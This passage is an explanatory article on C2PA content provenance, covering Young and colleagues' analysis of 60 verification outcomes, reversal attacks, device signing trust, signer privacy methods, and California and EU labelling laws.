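Marcus was writing for BBC News Labs about a trial with BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team. Many pictures that reach a newsroom come from phones and cameras that don't sign anything, so BBC journalists checked such material by hand, comparing places, weather and other sources, and attached a signed account of their checks. One of the first stories to carry these credentials covered armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti. This method lets a publisher vouch for footage it did not film, but it doesn't give the "glass-to-glass" record that Horvitz wanted.

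More devices can now sign photos and video as they capture them. Irdeto's *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells video-security services, reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone can add provenance to photographs. It also describes a Sony camera, launched at the 2025 IBC conference, as the first professional C2PA video camera for journalism.

Live broadcasts needed a further change, because a publisher cannot list the hashes of footage it has not yet filmed. C2PA (2026) added support for live video in version 2.3 of the standard. SVTA, a streaming-industry alliance, publishes software that supports two methods of checking live video. In one, every short segment contains its own signed manifest. In the other, the opening segment carries the manifest and temporary keys, and each later segment needs only a small signed message. C2PA's announcement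 mentions broadcasting and streaming but not video calls, for which Horvitz had also wanted real-time provenance.

In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had "live applications" of Content Credentials. In another version of the announcement, it referred less precisely to "thousands of companies and organizations" that implement the standard and contribute to it. Neither number can be compared directly with Horvitz's 100 companies, and neither measures how many of the pictures people see have credentials.

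Microsoft's products mostly use provenance to label AI output. By February 2024, its image tool Designer supported Content Credentials. On 30 November, Microsoft (2026) described a broader system for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its Office programs, and linked it to the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that Copilot creates can carry C2PA credentials. The credentials may disappear once people edit a file, because the standard does not yet support Office's editing and co-authoring.

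Microsoft therefore adds two other markings. One is an identification code inside the file, which survives editing in Microsoft 365. It shows only that someone created or edited the document with an AI-enabled Office product, not whether AI wrote any particular passage. The other is a watermark in the AI-generated text itself, which can be detected with tools from the company that made the model. The watermark can survive copying, but rewriting the text can remove it.

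## How far can provenance be trusted?

A valid manifest for the newspaper's photograph of the flooded bridge shows that the newspaper signed it and that nobody has changed the picture or the manifest since. It doesn't show that the caption is right, or that the statements in the manifest were accurate when the newspaper signed them. According to C2PA, software also checks whether the signer is on a known trust list.

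Many pictures arrive without provenance information that can be checked, because platforms remove manifests, people edit files, and databases fail to respond. In their January 2026 report, Young and colleagues worked out what a checker can still conclude in each situation, then looked for ways an accurate result could mislead people.

### Sixty possible results

They assumed favourable conditions. A service in a secure data centre generates a picture, signs a manifest and adds a watermark. Databases link both the watermark's identification number and the picture's fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

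When a checker later examines the picture, the attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it, or be missing. The watermark test has five possible results: it leads to a stored manifest that matches the file, leads to one that doesn't, leads to an empty place in the database, finds no watermark, or can't be run. The fingerprint test has five equivalent results. Together these make 75 combinations, of which Young and colleagues list 60 as possible, though they don't consider the list exhaustive.

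Twenty of the 60 lead to high-confidence authentication, Microsoft's term for a check that ends in a valid signed manifest whose hash matches the file. In 16 of them, that manifest is still attached, and the checker can stop there because the watermark and fingerprint results make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. The hash still matches because C2PA computes it without the manifest.

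Of the remaining 40 combinations, Young and colleagues rate 10 as low confidence and 18 as lowest, and conclude that nothing can be asserted in the other 12. The lowest 18 all depend on a fingerprint. Different pictures can share a fingerprint, so Young and colleagues want a person to compare the pictures, and they reject fingerprints as a way to reach high confidence.

That rule seems too strict in the eight cases where the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file. A fingerprint search may be imprecise, but an exact hash match confirms that it found the right file.

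Young and colleagues expect most files to produce no useful result until C2PA is more common, so the 20 combinations don't mean that a third of pictures will pass. They also expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to be able to defeat all three methods.

### The photograph on social media

Suppose the newspaper has added a watermark to its bridge photograph, and a reader posts the picture on a platform that strips the manifest and re-encodes the image. Someone else downloads it and submits it to a checker:

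1. The checker finds no attached manifest.
2. It finds the watermark, which leads to the newspaper's stored manifest.
3. It hashes the downloaded picture and compares the result with the hash in that manifest.
4. The hashes differ, because re-encoding changed the bits.

The result is low confidence, even if the fingerprint also matches. The picture probably came from something the newspaper signed, but the checker can't tell whether compression was the only change. Someone might also have erased a warning sign from the bridge, and an edit that small could leave the fingerprint unchanged.

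Young and colleagues advise public tools to consider showing only high-confidence results, and to clearly mark any weaker ones they do show. If tools show only high-confidence results, the person checking the bridge photograph will learn nothing about the newspaper, even though the watermark survived and led to the right record. In Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Horvitz and his co-authors say that linked watermarks extend high confidence to a "broader volume" of media. The 60 combinations suggest that this gain is limited to files whose contents haven't changed, which excludes much of what people see on social platforms.

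Platforms could do more than better watermarks to fix this. Young and colleagues ask platforms to preserve manifests, let users download the full record, and explore adding a new manifest when they transform a file.

They also compared how platforms display provenance, using one image that Microsoft Designer made and signed in February 2026. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the Content Credentials symbol automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the examples show AI labels that the uploader chose to add. Someone trying to deceive viewers would be unlikely to add one. This was a small demonstration by a company with a stake in the result, so it can't show how often platforms keep or display credentials.

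Outside observers Castellanos and Santos also wrote in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (November 2026) that most content still carries no provenance. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee that July, The News International reported in *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), but membership alone doesn't ensure that a credential will survive an upload.

### Making a real picture look fake

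A reversal attack makes authentic media appear synthetic, or synthetic media appear authentic. In the main example from Young and colleagues, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool accurately records that AI changed part of the picture. A basic checker then reduces that record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", and viewers dismiss the whole photograph.

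Jessica Young, who co-chaired the study, gave a concrete example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. In it, a real photograph shows a stadium where 80% of the crowd supports the home team. Fans of the away team claim that the crowd is fake, and someone uses AI to make a small edit to one person in a corner. If a checker then labels the picture as AI-generated, the label appears to support the false claim.

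The proposed remedy is to show a thumbnail of the original and highlight the edited area. Viewers could then see that AI had changed one spectator and left the rest of the crowd alone. This works only if the detailed manifest survives and people look at it. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, since removing one person can change what a photograph appears to prove. Some phone apps apply AI touch-ups without their users realising, so more and more ordinary photographs will carry a simple "AI" label.

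Google's Gemini made the opposite mistake in October 2026. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) tested it on a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini identified Grimace as an addition but described the rest as a real photograph. Google's new public website for checking watermarks covers only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, so a negative result there doesn't show that a picture is real.

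Showing the edited area won't help if someone signs a synthetic picture with a false statement that a camera took it. The defence then depends on whether the signing device is trustworthy.

### Why a camera is harder to trust than a data centre

In a data centre, administrators are responsible for protecting the signing service, but the owner of a personal computer usually has full control of it and can alter the program that writes manifests. Hardware can stop someone from copying the private key, but it offers much less protection against an unauthorised program using that key. A manifest from such a computer can therefore have a valid signature and a matching hash but contain false statements. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot provide high-confidence results.

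They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of a device's hardware that isolate sensitive work from its other software. An enclave can store the key, assemble the manifest and sign it. It also needs a protected connection to the camera's sensor, or it could put a valid signature on a picture the sensor never captured. Phones are easier to secure than personal computers, since Android and iOS separate apps and can report whether the expected signing software is running unmodified. On a personal computer, developers would have to redesign most applications.

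C2PA responded in 2025 by launching a conformance programme, which maintains a public list of approved products and certificate authorities. Since version 2.3 of the standard, a signing certificate can indicate the security level of the device or software that uses it. A checker could then treat a signature from a basic camera more cautiously than one from a data centre. But C2PA had no guidance on how to display these levels when Young and colleagues wrote their report, and they worried that each platform would handle them differently.

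The highest level has already failed at least once. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed an AI-generated image that a public checker accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. On the list of 60 combinations, a valid attached manifest with a matching hash counts as high confidence, but the analysis assumed secure online signing, so it can't support the same confidence in a picture signed on a phone.

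Young and colleagues had anticipated this kind of failure, warning that even a careful checker might accept a false record if it still trusted the signer. They propose making certificates reflect a device's actual security and updating trust lists after incidents. These measures can limit the damage once somebody reports a problem, but withdrawing trust from a popular phone could cast doubt on its owners' genuine photographs.

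### Genuine footage without credentials

Some of the people with the most important footage have no secure device or reliable internet connection. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, worries about a divide between content with provenance and content without it. If viewers come to expect credentials, they may distrust a bystander who filmed an abuse on an old phone.

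WITNESS helped develop the provenance standards, and Young and colleagues thank Castellanos, who works there, for feedback on their report. But Castellanos and Santos argue that provenance may help only when it is present and preserved, and that the people who need reliable detection most still lack it. WITNESS therefore also runs a rapid-response service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with media forensics experts.

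Microsoft's report accepts much of this concern. Young and colleagues call for wider access to secure capture in places with poor connections, and for teaching and display choices that keep people from discrediting genuine media that lacks credentials. They also want companies to consider giving forensic investigators access to weaker signals that are unsuitable for the public.

Another proposal is for checkers to state explicitly that provenance "cannot be asserted", particularly once credentials are so common that their absence looks suspicious. The wording would need testing because some viewers might read it as a warning. Microsoft's 2020 prototype avoided that risk by leaving its icon blank.

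### Protecting the person who signs

Credentials can also endanger the people who have them. In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Masnick recounts a scenario from a WITNESS report on privacy. A documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require her to use C2PA-enabled software, which asked for her name, email address and country during setup. She has used no AI, but the provenance system could still help someone identify her.

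C2PA lets people sign under a pseudonym, but this doesn't make them untraceable. Christian Paquin, a Microsoft cryptographer who co-wrote the 2026 report, explains that the authority that issues a certificate can always recognise it. If someone uses one certificate repeatedly, viewers can also tell that the same person or device signed each picture. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to reduce these risks:

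| Method | Can viewers link pictures from the same signer? | Can the issuer trace the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate that the signer creates | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable (BBS) signature | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Partly |

Google uses a new certificate for each picture on the Pixel 10. This stops viewers from linking a photographer's pictures to each other, but it wouldn't protect the photographer if a government could compel the issuer to reveal who received a certificate.

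With a BBS signature, an issuer certifies several facts about a photographer, who can later prove one of them without disclosing the others. For example, a war photographer could show that a picture came from a member of a particular news agency without revealing which member.

A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The camera signs the picture as usual, and software later replaces the identifying details with a proof. Anyone with suitable software could verify that the signer had a valid certificate from a trusted authority and that nobody had altered the picture. Current checkers would need changes to read the proof.

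Paquin has built a prototype of the BBS and zero-knowledge methods, which Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* lists among its open-source work. Neither method would help the filmmaker until her software adopted it. Strong anonymity may also make it harder to identify and block a compromised camera, so a solution will need to address both privacy and device security.

### What the laws ask for

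Young and colleagues wrote their report as several governments were turning provenance into a legal duty. The California AI Transparency Act was still going through amendments in January 2026. The version they describe had three starting dates:

- **August 2026:** providers of generative AI must offer a visible label, add a hidden disclosure to AI-generated or altered content, and give the public a tool for checking it.
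- **January 2027:** large platforms must detect and display certain provenance data, and keep it where technically feasible. Services that host AI models must not knowingly offer systems that omit the required disclosures.
- **January 2028:** makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California must give users the option of adding provenance.

The Act requires AI disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues object that novices can remove visible marks and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. A provider could argue that the feasibility clause requires only the best available mark, but the wording may still lead the public to expect more durable marks than anyone can supply.

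Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is less demanding on this point. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026). Providers must mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the state of the art and differences between types of content. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

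Another problem is that California's Act requires platforms to display data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body, which could include older formats with no signature. Anyone can edit an unsigned capture date, so a platform could present a false date for a real photograph as provenance. Young and colleagues want laws and platforms to distinguish secure records from insecure ones.

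They also warn that people may trust a forged visible label without checking the signed record. National rules could add to the confusion by requiring different labels. A 2025 proposal in India, for example, called for a label or identifier covering 10% of an image's surface. Young and colleagues recommend a single standard mark that people can interpret consistently across countries.

### Has Microsoft followed its own advice?

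On 19 February 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Microsoft "hasn't committed to following its own recommendations", as quoted in HIFA's *MIT* (2026), a post on a health-information forum. Under many of the recommendations, companies need only "consider" or "explore" a measure, so even a formal commitment might have left Microsoft considerable freedom.

Microsoft's Paint and Photos apps now link a hidden watermark in AI images to the attached Content Credentials, which is close to the report's main technical recommendation. In August 2026, Office Watch described a developer's analysis of the apps, which found that the watermark contains an identification number and the credentials repeat it. The analysis doesn't establish that a public checker can use the number to recover a missing manifest.

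The same feature raises a privacy question. A Microsoft server issues the number after receiving the user's prompt, even when the user's own computer generates the image. Office Watch infers that Microsoft could match an image to an account, and notes that Article 50 doesn't require an identifier specific to a user. The inference is plausible, but Office Watch doesn't show that Microsoft has traced anyone this way.

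Microsoft 365's layered marks also broadly fit the report's advice to combine methods. Bing has begun to put a visible "Made with AI" label on the corner of some advertising images, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Bing & Microsoft Ads With Made With AI Label*. By the report's reasoning, such a label is useful for honest disclosure but weak protection against forgery unless a signed record supports it. LinkedIn lets members flag posts as part of its effort to identify AI-generated content, according to Castillo (2026) in *LinkedIn rolls out tools to determine AI-generated content on its platform*. Those flags record members' opinions, which can be wrong, and don't authenticate a file.

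Microsoft has also started research on how people interpret provenance, one of the largest gaps that Young and colleagues identified. Microsoft Research's *Project Provenance* (2026) describes studies of tools for AI-modified media and of labels for different degrees of AI involvement. The April announcement gave no results, so designers couldn't yet use it to choose a display that would stop a trivial edit from discrediting a real photograph.
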